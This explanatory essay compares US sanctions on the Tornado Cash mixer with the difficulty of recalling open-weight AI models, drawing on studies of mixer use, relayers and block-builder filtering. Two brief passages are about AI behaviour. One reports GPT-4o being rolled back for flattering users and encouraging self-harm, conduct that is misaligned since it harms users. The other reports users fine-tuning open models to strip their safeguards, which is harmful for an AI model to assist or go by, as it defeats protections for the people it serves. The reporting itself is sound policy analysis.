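# Sanctions on Immutable Smart Contracts and the Control of Released Model Weights

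## What does it mean that software cannot be recalled?

To recall software is to make it unavailable or unusable to people who already have access to it. Most software remains under its maker's control after release. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a phone app, for example, can push an update, shut down the servers behind the app, or close accounts. Immutable smart contracts and open-weight AI models, however, appear impossible to recall. An immutable smart contract is a program on a blockchain that nobody, including its developers, can change, switch off or remove. An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download and run.

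Governments have still tried to control such software, mostly on blockchains. The best-documented case is Tornado Cash, a privacy tool on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the US sanctions lists, sanctioned it for laundering the proceeds of cybercrime, some of them North Korean. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that its immutable contracts were not property the Treasury could block. There is much less history of governments trying to control open-weight models. By September 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it. The blockchain record may therefore be useful evidence about released models, but only to the extent that the two technologies are alike.

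### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger like a bank's, except that a network of independent computers keeps it jointly and anyone can read it. The network groups new transactions into blocks, each block builds on all the earlier ones, and the record is meant to be permanent. Ethereum is one such network, and its currency is ether (ETH). A user holds ether at an address, which works like an account number, and spends it with a private key, which works like a password.

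Blockchain payments are far from anonymous, though many people think they are because addresses carry no names. Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, point out that anyone who links an address to a person may see that person's entire transaction history, and that the data stay available for better analysis later. If Alice's friends repay her for dinner in ether, they all learn her address and can look up its other transactions.

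Ethereum also has accounts with no private key. These are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. A contract has functions, which are the things it can do, and state variables, which are its memory. A simple one might have a single function, store(), that takes a number from the sender and writes it into memory. Contracts can also hold money, which stays there until it meets the code's conditions for paying it out.

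The legal and practical difficulties start with who can change the code. Judge Don Willett's opinion for the appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) distinguishes mutable contracts, which a person or group manages and may change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove from the blockchain. A mutable contract can become immutable, but once its managers have given up control, nobody can regain it.

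### One Tornado Cash deposit, step by step

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service or program that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that withdrawals cannot be matched to deposits. The simplest mixers are businesses. A customer sends coins to the operator and privately names a recipient, and the operator pays the recipient from the pool. The operator could steal the coins, and even an honest one knows who paid whom.

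Tornado Cash, which launched in August 2019, replaces the operator with smart contracts. This makes the design difficult because the contract must pay only depositors, and pay out each deposit only once, yet keep no record of which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

Suppose Alice wants to move 1 ETH out of public view. Following the account in Nadler and Schär, with their notation:

1. Alice's computer picks two long random numbers, k and r. Together they are her secret note. If she loses it she loses the money, and anyone who steals it can take the money.
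2. The computer calculates a commitment, C = H₁(k‖r), where k‖r is the two numbers written end to end. H₁ is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short fingerprint and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. C therefore pins down Alice's note without revealing it.
3. Alice sends exactly 1 ETH and C to the 1 ETH pool. The contract adds C to its list of deposits, which has room for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, and updates R, a single fingerprint of the whole list.
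4. Some time later she creates a fresh address, A, with no history. Her computer calculates a second fingerprint, φ = H₂(k), and a zero-knowledge proof, P. The proof shows that whoever made it knows the k and r behind *some* commitment on the list, and that φ comes from the same k. It gives away nothing else, including which commitment it is.
5. The contract receives A, R, P and φ. It checks that the proof is valid and that φ has never appeared before. If both tests pass it sends 1 ETH to A and records φ as spent.

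The last check stops Alice from withdrawing twice. The same k always yields the same φ, so a second attempt would show a number already on the spent list. Nobody watching can trace φ back to C without knowing k.

The sums are fixed (the ether pools take 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ETH) because if Alice could put in 1.37 ETH and take out 1.37 ETH, the amount alone would connect the two transactions.

Every Ethereum transaction requires a fee, called gas, and Alice's new address has no ether to pay it when she withdraws. If she sends ether there from her old wallet, the transfer publicly links the two addresses. She can instead use a relayer, a third party that submits the withdrawal for her and pays the gas. In an example from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ETH of a 1 ETH withdrawal and the new address receives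 0.98 ETH. A user who withdraws without a relayer pays the gas directly and receives the full 1 ETH. Cristodaro and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy relayer might censor users or misdirect their funds. A relayer can certainly refuse service, but the risk of misdirected funds seems overstated, because the proof covers the destination address and changing that address would invalidate it.

Alice's privacy depends on her anonymity set, the group of deposits that her withdrawal could have come from as far as an observer can tell. If hers is the only deposit in the pool, the withdrawal must be hers. If the pool holds 1,000 equal deposits from 1,000 different addresses, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right one, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). With N such deposits, the chance is 1/N, provided the observer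 has no other information.

The observer often does have other information. Nadler and Schär found a significant number of users who withdrew to the same address they had deposited from, which defeats the purpose. They also describe a subtler leak. Suppose a pool has taken ten deposits and paid out five withdrawals. Each withdrawal refers to a snapshot of the deposit list, the R in step 4. If all five refer to snapshots from when the list had five entries or fewer, none of the last five depositors could have made those withdrawals. The set of possible depositors can therefore be much smaller than the total number of deposits, even if the cryptography is sound. Alice's privacy also depends on other people using the pool. The contract would run just as well if she were its only user, but it would give her no privacy.

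### How the developers gave up control

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were among the developers of Tornado Cash, and in its first months users had to trust them in two ways. First, the developers could change the pool contracts and kept control over users' funds, through a wallet that needed several people's keys. Second, zero-knowledge proofs of the type Tornado Cash uses need a one-time setup that takes in secret random data, and anybody who kept those data could forge proofs and withdraw money without depositing any. The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) noted that only project members had taken part in the setup for the earlier versions.

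The "trusted setup ceremony" of May 2020 dealt with the forgery problem. Contributors took turns to add their own random secret to the setup and were then supposed to destroy it. If even one of them did, nobody can forge a proof. There were 1,114 contributions, 450 from people who gave their identity and 664 anonymous. Nadler and Schär see an advantage in the mixture, because known contributors might collude or face blackmail while a single person might pose as many anonymous ones. (For the same reason, 1,114 contributions need not mean 1,114 people.)

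The ceremony ended on 10 May but did not lock the contracts. Three days later the team was still planning to test the system before making it impossible to modify. A contract update on 18 May locked the contracts by removing the developers' key, according to CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020). Storm told CoinDesk that the result was "completely trustless and unstoppable." Willett's opinion treats the two steps as one and describes the ceremony as the event in which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became irreversibly immutable. The distinction hardly matters for the legal question, but it matters technically. The ceremony removed the ability to forge withdrawals, and the update removed the ability to rewrite the code. Someone who could forge withdrawals could empty a contract even if its code were immutable.

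Much of Tornado Cash could still be changed after the lock. The developers then announced a governance body whose members vote with a token, TORN. Their votes control the official website, the registry of relayers, and the router, a contract that passes deposits and withdrawals to the pools. The pools, however, had no administrator and could not be paused or upgraded, according to L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash* page in October 2026, which also showed that the critical contracts had not changed since 18 May 2020.

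These outer parts are optional in principle, since a user can send a transaction straight to a pool and pay the gas without a relayer. But L2BEAT treats the website as critical for average users, because a tampered version can steal their money and compromise their privacy, as happened in 2024. Brownworth and colleagues report that an attacker also gained full control of governance in May 2023, and that the price of TORN dropped 40 percent before the attacker chose to give up control. The attacker gained no authority over the pools, because governance has none.

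### Weights, copies and derivatives

An AI model, as the term is used here, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a much shorter description of how to calculate with them. To run a language model, a computer splits the user's text into fragments, turns these into lists of numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The computer can do all of this without a connection to the developer.

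The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send requests to its own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

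An open-weights release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data, which the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who has the weights can therefore run and change the model, but usually cannot rebuild it from scratch.

How easily copies spread depends partly on their size, and the arithmetic is short:

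bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A parameter is one of the model's numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. 问舟 (2026) remarked on the gap between being able to download a model and being able to run it at home in a report on the release for the technology site ITHome, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Each step of the calculation uses only about 104 billion of the parameters, but the machine has to store all of them, and a single consumer graphics card has far too little memory for that.

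Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the strongest open-weight model as of early December 2026. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on a composite index, against 58 for the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights but did not publish them until early November. The best models whose weights were already out in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind. These models, which can no longer be recalled, are therefore roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling three to six months ago.

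Holders of weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Because the model has already learned language and a great deal else, fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. People also merge several models by combining their weights, or compress a model by rounding its weights, as described above. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is called a derivative. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the current leader is a derivative, though one made by the original developer.

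Some derivatives are less welcome to the original developer. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and filters outside the model are trivial to switch off.

### Three properties in one phrase

People who say that either technology "cannot be recalled" tend to conflate three claims: that nobody can alter the software, that nobody can delete it, and that nobody can stop a particular person from using it.

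An immutable contract cannot be changed, deleted, or closed to particular users. There is no key that can change the Tornado Cash pools. Deleting them would require removing them from the whole network, and Brownworth and colleagues count about 7,500 computers that each maintain the state of the Ethereum ledger. The pools cannot exclude particular users because the withdrawal function checks a proof and a list of spent deposits, but does not check who is withdrawing.

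An immutable contract still depends on the network that runs it. A transaction takes effect only once it is in a block, and it is usually put there by a block builder, a specialised firm or program that chooses which transactions go into the next block. If every builder and every validator (the participants who propose and verify blocks) refused to include transactions that use the contract, it would still exist but nobody could use it. Ethereum's participants could also agree to change the network's rules. The contract's code cannot prevent either.

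Weights differ from a contract in that any holder can alter them, though only in the holder's own copy. Any holder can also delete a copy, but nobody can delete them all. Weights are still less certain to last than a contract, because they survive only if people keep the file. A popular model is safe from deletion, while an obscure one might vanish when its only host takes it down. Nobody can stop a person who has both the file and the hardware from using the model. A person who lacks the hardware for a 1.4-terabyte model has to rent hardware or use a hosted version, and the provider of either can refuse.

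The deeper difference, I would argue on behalf of the comparison's critics, is easy to miss if one looks only at permanence.

A contract is a single running instance. Everyone who uses the 1 ETH pool sends transactions to the same public address, so an authority can put that address on a sanctions list and watch who still transacts with it. Anyone can copy the code to a new address, and Nadler and Schär expect regulators who chase such copies to end up playing "whack-a-mole." But a new copy starts with an empty pool and therefore no anonymity set, so for a while it is much less useful than the original. Model weights, by contrast, exist as many private copies, each as good as the first. One person can make full use of a copy on a disconnected machine without leaving a public trace.

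A bug in an immutable contract remains for everyone who uses it. A developer can correct a fault in a model and publish new weights, but nobody has to install them, and the old file still works.

### The possible control points

Software that is hard to recall may still depend on control points, which are people or companies whose cooperation is needed to use it and who can be ordered or persuaded to withhold that cooperation. Five possible control points recur in both technologies, and users need some more than others. A Tornado Cash user can skip the website and the relayer but not the block builder or validator, while someone running a small model on a laptop may need nobody after downloading it.

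| Control point | Tornado Cash | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developers, who since May 2020 cannot change the pools but can write new code | The company that trained the model, which decides on future releases but has no hold on existing copies |
| Host of the files | Sites that carry the source code, such as GitHub; the contracts themselves sit on every Ethereum node | Sites that carry the weights, such as Hugging Face, and any mirrors (copies kept at other addresses) |
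| Interface | The website through which ordinary users deposit and withdraw | Chat apps, hosted services, and programs for running models locally |
| Infrastructure | Block builders, validators and relayers | Cloud companies, data centres and suppliers of chips |
| User | The person who deposits or withdraws | The person or firm that runs or fine-tunes the model |

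## What did the sanctions do to the use of Tornado Cash?

Use of Tornado Cash fell steeply after August 2022 and stayed low for two and a half years, but it never stopped. It rose again after the US Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The pools' code did not change while the sanctions were in force, so the effect came entirely from users who stayed away and companies that stopped serving them.

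### What OFAC prohibited

On 8 August 2022, OFAC added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons under an executive order against foreign cyberattacks. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the mixer since 2019. Over $455 million of that came from one theft by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group already under US sanctions. More than $96 million came from the June robbery of the Harmony bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, and at least $7.8 million came from the robbery of the Nomad bridge six days before the announcement.

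The Treasury's $7 billion is close to everything anyone had deposited in Tornado Cash before the sanctions, so it is probably not a measure of crime. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* audits every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal on Ethereum up to 12 August 2026, and its quarterly figures add up to about $7.4 billion of ether deposited by the end of June 2022. The three thefts the Treasury named come to about $560 million. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, cite an estimate by Nadler and Schär that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

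The listing barred US persons, and anyone inside the United States, from any dealing in Tornado Cash's property. They could not send it funds or receive funds or services from it, and they had to freeze and report any of its property they held. OFAC (2022) identified the target by its website and a series of Ethereum addresses. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) counted 132 Ethereum addresses on the whole sanctions list, 90 of them belonging to Tornado Cash. Most of the 90 were smart contracts, which OFAC had never listed before.

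An American with money in a pool on 8 August could not lawfully withdraw it. In guidance published in September, OFAC promised to look favourably on requests for a licence to withdraw if they involved no other sanctionable conduct, according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. OFAC also confirmed that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the code.

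On 8 November OFAC replaced the August listing with a new one. The new listing added a second legal basis, an order aimed at the government of North Korea (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives*, 2022). Treasury also warned foreign banks that they could lose access to the US banking system if they knowingly provided significant services to Tornado Cash. New guidance, which the law firm Orrick (2022) summarised, defined the sanctioned "person" as a partnership, association or other organisation. OFAC was thus sanctioning a group of people and treating the contracts as their property. The appeals court later rejected the claim that the immutable contracts were property.

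Most people outside the United States could lawfully go on using the mixer. Even perfect obedience would not have brought use down to zero.

### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues, in their study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treated the sanctions announcement as a natural experiment. They counted deposits and withdrawals in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weekly averages before and after 8 August 2022. Deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. The number of addresses making a first deposit fell from about 297 a week to 70. The governance token, TORN, lost 60 percent of its market value within days, more than in the governance attack of May 2023. Its price had peaked the day before the announcement, so traders evidently had no warning.

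Cristodaro and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, found a larger drop, of more than 90 percent within a month of the listing, on each of the blockchains they tracked until 19 June 2025 (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon). Tornado Cash activity fell about as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as on Ethereum, even though those two chains have weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this was because users often moved money through Ethereum before mixing it, and because the large wallets apply the same compliance software on every chain.

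The difference between 72 and 90 percent comes mostly from the choice of "before" and "after":

| Study | What it compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average week since January 2020 with average week to December 2023 | 72% of deposits and withdrawals |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Busy weeks before the listing with the weeks up to a month after it | Over 90% of deposits and withdrawals |
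| Wahrstätter and colleagues | July 2022 with October 2022 | 90% of deposits and withdrawals |
| Bitquery | April to June 2022 with October to December 2022 | 87% of deposits |

The New York average goes back to early 2020, when hardly anyone used Tornado Cash, so it understates how busy the mixer was when OFAC acted. Its "after" period also includes a slight recovery in 2023. The Zurich baseline is too high. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but they count only 201,751 Ethereum deposits in the whole history of the pools, about a year's worth at that rate, so the weekly figure looks like a peak. A fair summary is that use fell by nearly nine tenths from its level in mid-2022, then settled at roughly a quarter of its long-run average.

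The studies disagree more about the money left in the pools, which matters because unclaimed deposits make up the anonymity set. Brownworth and colleagues found more unclaimed deposits after the sanctions than before in every pool except the 100 ETH one. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months.

Here too the New York baseline includes the start-up period. Bitquery's figures show 4,841 ETH in the pools at the end of March 2020 and 213,623 ETH at the end of June 2022, so a pool could lose much of its peak balance and still be above the average. The 100 ETH pool, the one that shrank, holds most of the value. Across all four pools, the changes add up to a drop of about 2,000 ETH from the earlier average.

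The Zurich figure seems too pessimistic. According to Bitquery, the balance fell 59 percent in three months, to 87,962 ETH at the end of September 2022, but recovered to 128,167 ETH by the end of 2023. Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals also suggest that the figure is too pessimistic. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool and multiplying by the pool's size gives a balance of about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly 30 percent less than in June 2022.

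However, a large balance is weak evidence that a mixer is working well, because it can include money whose owners have lost the secret note or are afraid to withdraw. Brownworth and colleagues take the balances as a sign that the pools still provided privacy, but concede that having fewer new addresses and transactions weakened it.

### Where the users went

Neither study has a control group. Cristodaro and colleagues say they would have liked to compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that escaped the sanctions, but there may not have been one. Wu and Bear, of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that average daily transactions across all Ethereum privacy services were 48 percent lower during the sanctions than before them. Fear of the sanctions spread to services OFAC had never named, so those services are poor controls.

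Cryptocurrency prices also fell during 2022. Brownworth and colleagues allowed for the prices of bitcoin and ether when they studied the TORN token, but not when they counted deposits. A weak market could hardly explain a fall of nine tenths in deposits in two months, but it could well explain some of the low use in 2023. One pool, for a token that represents bitcoin, was already falling out of use and received its last genuine deposit a month before the listing.

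A fall in the use of Tornado Cash also need not mean a fall in mixing. Cristodaro and colleagues could not see users who swapped coins privately or moved to another chain, though Wu and Bear could see some of them. Railgun, another Ethereum privacy service, grew from 13 percent of the transactions on such services in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025, when Tornado Cash had 25 percent. Since May 2023 Railgun has checked each deposit against lists of stolen and sanctioned funds, and its users can later prove to an exchange that their money passed the check. The shares do not show that the same people moved from one service to the other, and Railgun faced less competition once Tornado Cash shrank. Still, people kept using privacy services, and much of that use moved to one that screens deposits.

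After the sanctions, the share of Tornado Cash depositors who had received their funds from a centralised exchange fell from about 14 percent to less than 3 percent. Centralised exchanges are companies that normally check their customers' identities.

### After the sanctions ended

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, and deposits rose over the rest of the year. Bitquery counted 4,398 in the first quarter, 9,520 in the second and 17,488 in the fourth. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end three months after the removal, saw no substantial rebound and concluded that lost confidence is difficult to restore. That conclusion came too early, though the second-quarter rise, from about 340 deposits a week to 730, is easy to miss on a chart scaled to the peaks of 2022.

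The timing suggests that users responded more to the delisting than to the court ruling that the sanctions were unlawful. The appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, but deposits stayed flat through March 2025. In April, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose by 69 percent and the number of depositing wallets rose by 134 percent.

Tornado Cash has fully recovered by some measures but not by others. The annual number of deposits is at a record, 6 percent above its previous peak, and the pools held 273,304 ETH in August 2026, more than at any time before the sanctions. But a third fewer wallets make deposits, and many of the new deposits are tiny. In July 2026, the busiest month ever, the 0.1 ETH pool received 65 percent of deposits but only 0.6 percent of the ether. The hundred largest depositors now supply 42 percent of the money, up from 24 percent before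 the sanctions.

On 5 November 2025, sixteen new wallets, each funded by a single transfer from a different wallet, began depositing within three hours of one another. The pools took in 106,940 ETH in 24 hours, and three of the sixteen wallets deposited exactly 5,200 ETH each. Bitquery reasonably infers that the deposits followed one plan, though it does not say whose. Such deposits nominally enlarge the anonymity set, but if one person made hundreds of them, the set contains far fewer people than the balance suggests.

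### The companies between the user and the pool

The official website went offline soon after the listing. Wahrstätter and colleagues think this is a reasonable explanation for the fall in use, since most people could not have operated the contracts without the website. GitHub also temporarily removed the code, which made it harder to put up a replacement site.

Major wallets also disabled access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, according to Cristodaro and colleagues, and some node providers (companies that pass a wallet's transactions on to the network) refused to forward Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues add that some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. The websites of several trading and lending services even turned away people who had only received money from Tornado Cash. A user could therefore withdraw ether from Tornado Cash and then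 have difficulty spending it.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, a token worth one dollar, froze all the USDC that the Tornado Cash contracts held. The immutability of those contracts did not prevent this, because USDC is itself a smart contract and Circle administers it. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) explains that the issuer puts an address on a blacklist within the token's contract, and every later attempt to move tokens from that address fails. The pools for USDC and its rival USDT went two full years without a deposit, according to Bitquery. Ether has no issuer, so nobody could freeze the ether pools in this way.

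Three of Tornado Cash's largest relayers handled their last withdrawal within days of the sanctions listing, one of them on the day itself. Seven of the ten largest left and never returned. The twenty largest relayers now handle 81 percent of relayed withdrawals, up from 60 percent before the sanctions.

Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions with Blender.io, a bitcoin mixer run as a business, after OFAC sanctioned it in May 2022. This was probably because its website disappeared and its customers had no contract to use instead. Tornado Cash, by contrast, still had 1,630 deposits and withdrawals in October 2022.

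### Getting a transaction into a block

When the sanctions began in August 2022, Ethereum still relied on miners to put transactions into blocks. Ethermine, which controlled 22 percent of Ethereum's mining power, had been producing about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions, a third of all such blocks. After the sanctions, it produced about 21 a day. The number fell by 50 to 65 percent among the other large miners, partly because there were fewer Tornado Cash transactions to include, and none of them stopped completely.

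On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, and most validators soon began to take their blocks from block builders, through services called relays (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers). Until a validator commits to a block, the relay shows it only who built the block and how much the validator would earn. Both builders and relays could exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Flashbots ran the largest builder and the largest relay, and in the first two months its relay carried 46 percent of all Ethereum blocks. Wahrstätter and colleagues found no Tornado Cash deposits or withdrawals in those blocks.

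In *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023) studied the period to March 2023 and found significant gaps in the filtering that relays had promised, and that transactions with sanctioned addresses were twice as likely to appear in blocks that validators had built themselves. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of measures against the reordering of transactions, none of the compliant relays adapted promptly when OFAC added the TORN token's address to its sanctions list in November 2022.

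The sanctions caused a short delay for users. Wahrstätter and colleagues compared Tornado Cash transactions with others that paid similar fees and were included in the same blocks. In November 2022, the Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 29.3 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds for the others. *SoK* gives medians of 14.93 and 8.87 seconds. Mixer users have no deadlines to meet, so the delay does them almost no harm.

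The arithmetic shows why filtering by many builders achieves so little. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Suppose that a share p of blocks exclude a transaction, and that it is a matter of chance who makes the next block. Then, on average:

extra delay = 12 × p / (1 − p) seconds

If 46 percent of blocks exclude the transaction, the extra delay is about 10 seconds. At 79 percent, the highest share of filtered blocks that Blockworks reported from a monitoring site, it is 45 seconds. At 99 percent it is 20 minutes.

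Validators could do more harm by also rejecting other validators' blocks. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that if more than half of validators did this, the network could no longer guarantee that a given transaction would ever be included. Brownworth and colleagues saw no such attempt up to the end of 2023.

### The builders' retreat in August 2023

On 17 August 2023, a federal district court upheld the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of the month, builders of 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. (This is presumably a share of the blocks made by the twelve large builders they tracked, who made about 79 percent of all blocks in the sample.) They attribute this to legal clarity, since several of these builders had regularly included such transactions while the Treasury's authority was in doubt. I would put less weight on the ruling,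 because federal prosecutors announced charges against the developers Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and the data cannot show which event led the builders to stop.

From then until early December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the tracked builders processed went through one firm, Titan Builder, which had made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. Brownworth and colleagues call this a sign of fragility, and it does look precarious. But if Titan had stopped, smaller builders, or validators who build their own blocks, could still have included the transactions. Even if Titan had been the only builder willing to take them, the formula above gives an extra wait of only about 100 seconds.

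Bitquery's count of deposits fell only slightly, from 4,531 in the third quarter of 2023 to 4,207 in the fourth. The most widespread refusal by any group of intermediaries in the network therefore had much less effect on use than the loss of the website, the relayers and the exchanges a year earlier.

Brownworth and colleagues found that priority fees, the tips users add to get into a block sooner, were 15 to 23 percent lower in blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. They conclude that the builders and validators who still included these transactions had philosophical rather than financial motives. The lower fees do rule out the idea that Tornado Cash users were paying a premium to have their transactions included, but the builders and validators may simply have been indifferent. A builder with no filter will include any transaction that pays, and leaving one out takes extra work and loses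 a little income.

The validators who propose blocks hardly changed their behaviour. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the New York study's authors, reports that the two largest proposers, who together proposed about 40 percent of blocks, accepted blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Some other proposers never accepted such blocks. Proposers cannot inspect a block before choosing it, but they can usually tell from the builder whether it will contain Tornado Cash transactions, so those who wanted to avoid them could.

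Filtering has since become less common. According to the monitoring site MEV Watch, relays that filter by the OFAC list accounted for about 16 percent of relay deliveries in late November 2026. The block builder Titan was building 53 percent of blocks at the time. Tornado Cash is no longer on the OFAC list, so the 16 percent measures how much of the network would be ready to filter its transactions again.

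### Cooperation and distance from the user

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that cooperation with the sanctions weakened with distance from the transaction. By "cooperation" they mean only behaviour that does not help Tornado Cash transactions through. Users reacted most, builders less and proposers less again, while the computers that keep copies of the ledger went on accepting every valid block. The researchers could not tell which participants were American, so a builder who did not cooperate may have broken no law.

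Legal exposure explains part of the pattern. An American who deposits money in a sanctioned pool is clearly dealing with it, but nobody had established whether a validator breaks the law by accepting a block that someone else has filled. The August 2023 retreat is a partial exception to the pattern, because most large builders then cooperated about as thoroughly as users had.

The number of people who have to refuse is a better explanation. Each user who stays away reduces use by one user, but when a builder refuses a transaction, it and its fee go to the next builder. Sanctions on users therefore work in proportion to how many obey, while sanctions on builders accomplish almost nothing until nearly all builders obey. *Censorship Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, a University of Amsterdam study, likewise finds that partial enforcement cannot remove sanctioned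 transactions from the network. Websites and relayers fall in between because substitutes existed, but an ordinary user had to find them and trust them with money.

### Were North Korean hackers hindered?

There is less evidence about how the sanctions affected launderers, their intended target, because the blockchain does not record who depositors are. The best reason to think the sanctions hurt large-scale launderers is that they had less of other people's money to hide among afterwards. The $455 million that the Treasury attributed to Lazarus equals about a third of the value of all ether deposited in the second quarter of 2022. In the last quarter of that year, all users together deposited $84.5 million, so a thief with a similar haul would have been hiding mainly among his own deposits.

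Wu and Bear report that criminals first moved to other mixers, which the authorities then sanctioned or seized, and that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely replaced mixers with bridges and decentralised exchanges. Switching took time and effort, but the hackers still had ways to move the money.

Smaller thieves often kept using Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study that found that attackers used it in 78 percent of Ethereum-related security incidents between the sanctions and the middle of 2025. The two findings are compatible if most incidents are small and there are few big thieves. Together with the disappearance of depositors funded by exchanges, they suggest that the sanctions drove away lawful users more effectively than criminals.

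The analytics firm Chainalysis found that the value flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the listing, Blockworks reports. But the Harmony theft alone had supplied 65.7 percent of the stolen money that arrived in the 60 days before the listing. Much of that flow would have ended even without the sanctions, once the thieves had finished depositing.

Since the delisting, Tornado Cash has again taken in very large sums. Deposits totaled $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. On 23 July 2026 the pools received about $57 million, including $44 million from the attacker who had robbed the trading platform Drift, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). The attacker deposited the $44 million in less than two hours.

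## Would the same pressure reduce the use of an open-weight model?

The same pressure would probably reduce the use of an open-weight model by much less. The fall in Tornado Cash use partly reinforced itself, because each user who left made the mixer less private for the rest. An open-weight model works equally well however many people stop using it. Legal uncertainty can still deter companies and public bodies, but in the closest real case, the restrictions on Chinese models in 2025 and 2026, use of those models rose steeply over the same period.

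### How a mixer empties

Cristodaro and colleagues liken the withdrawals after August 2022 to a run on a bank. The run works like this:

1. OFAC lists the mixer. Some users take fright, and others lose the website or wallet they relied on.
2. These users withdraw their money or stop making deposits.
3. The pool now holds fewer unclaimed deposits, so an observer has a better chance of matching any remaining user's withdrawal to a deposit.
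4. The mixer is now worth less even to people who do not fear the sanctions. Some of them leave too, which repeats step 3.

How fast this goes depends on the size of the pool. One departure from a pool of N equal deposits raises the observer's chance of a correct guess by:

1/(N − 1) − 1/N = 1/(N(N − 1))

In a pool of 1,000 deposits, that is about one in a million, too small for anyone to notice. In a pool of 10, it is one in 90. A large pool can therefore lose many users before the loop matters, but a small one can collapse almost at once.

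The Polygon blockchain fits this pattern. Its two pools for the largest sums, which took 1,167 and 31 deposits in total, fell out of use almost immediately. The two pools for smaller sums, with 10,568 and 6,441 deposits, stayed in light use. Their users also had less money at risk, which may explain some of the difference. Ethereum's much busier pools never emptied.

### The step that weights lack

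A government can name an open-weight model or its developer, and some users will then stop using the model, so steps 1 and 2 can happen. Step 3 cannot, because the model gives the same answers however many people run it, so a user who does not fear the government has no new reason to stop using it.

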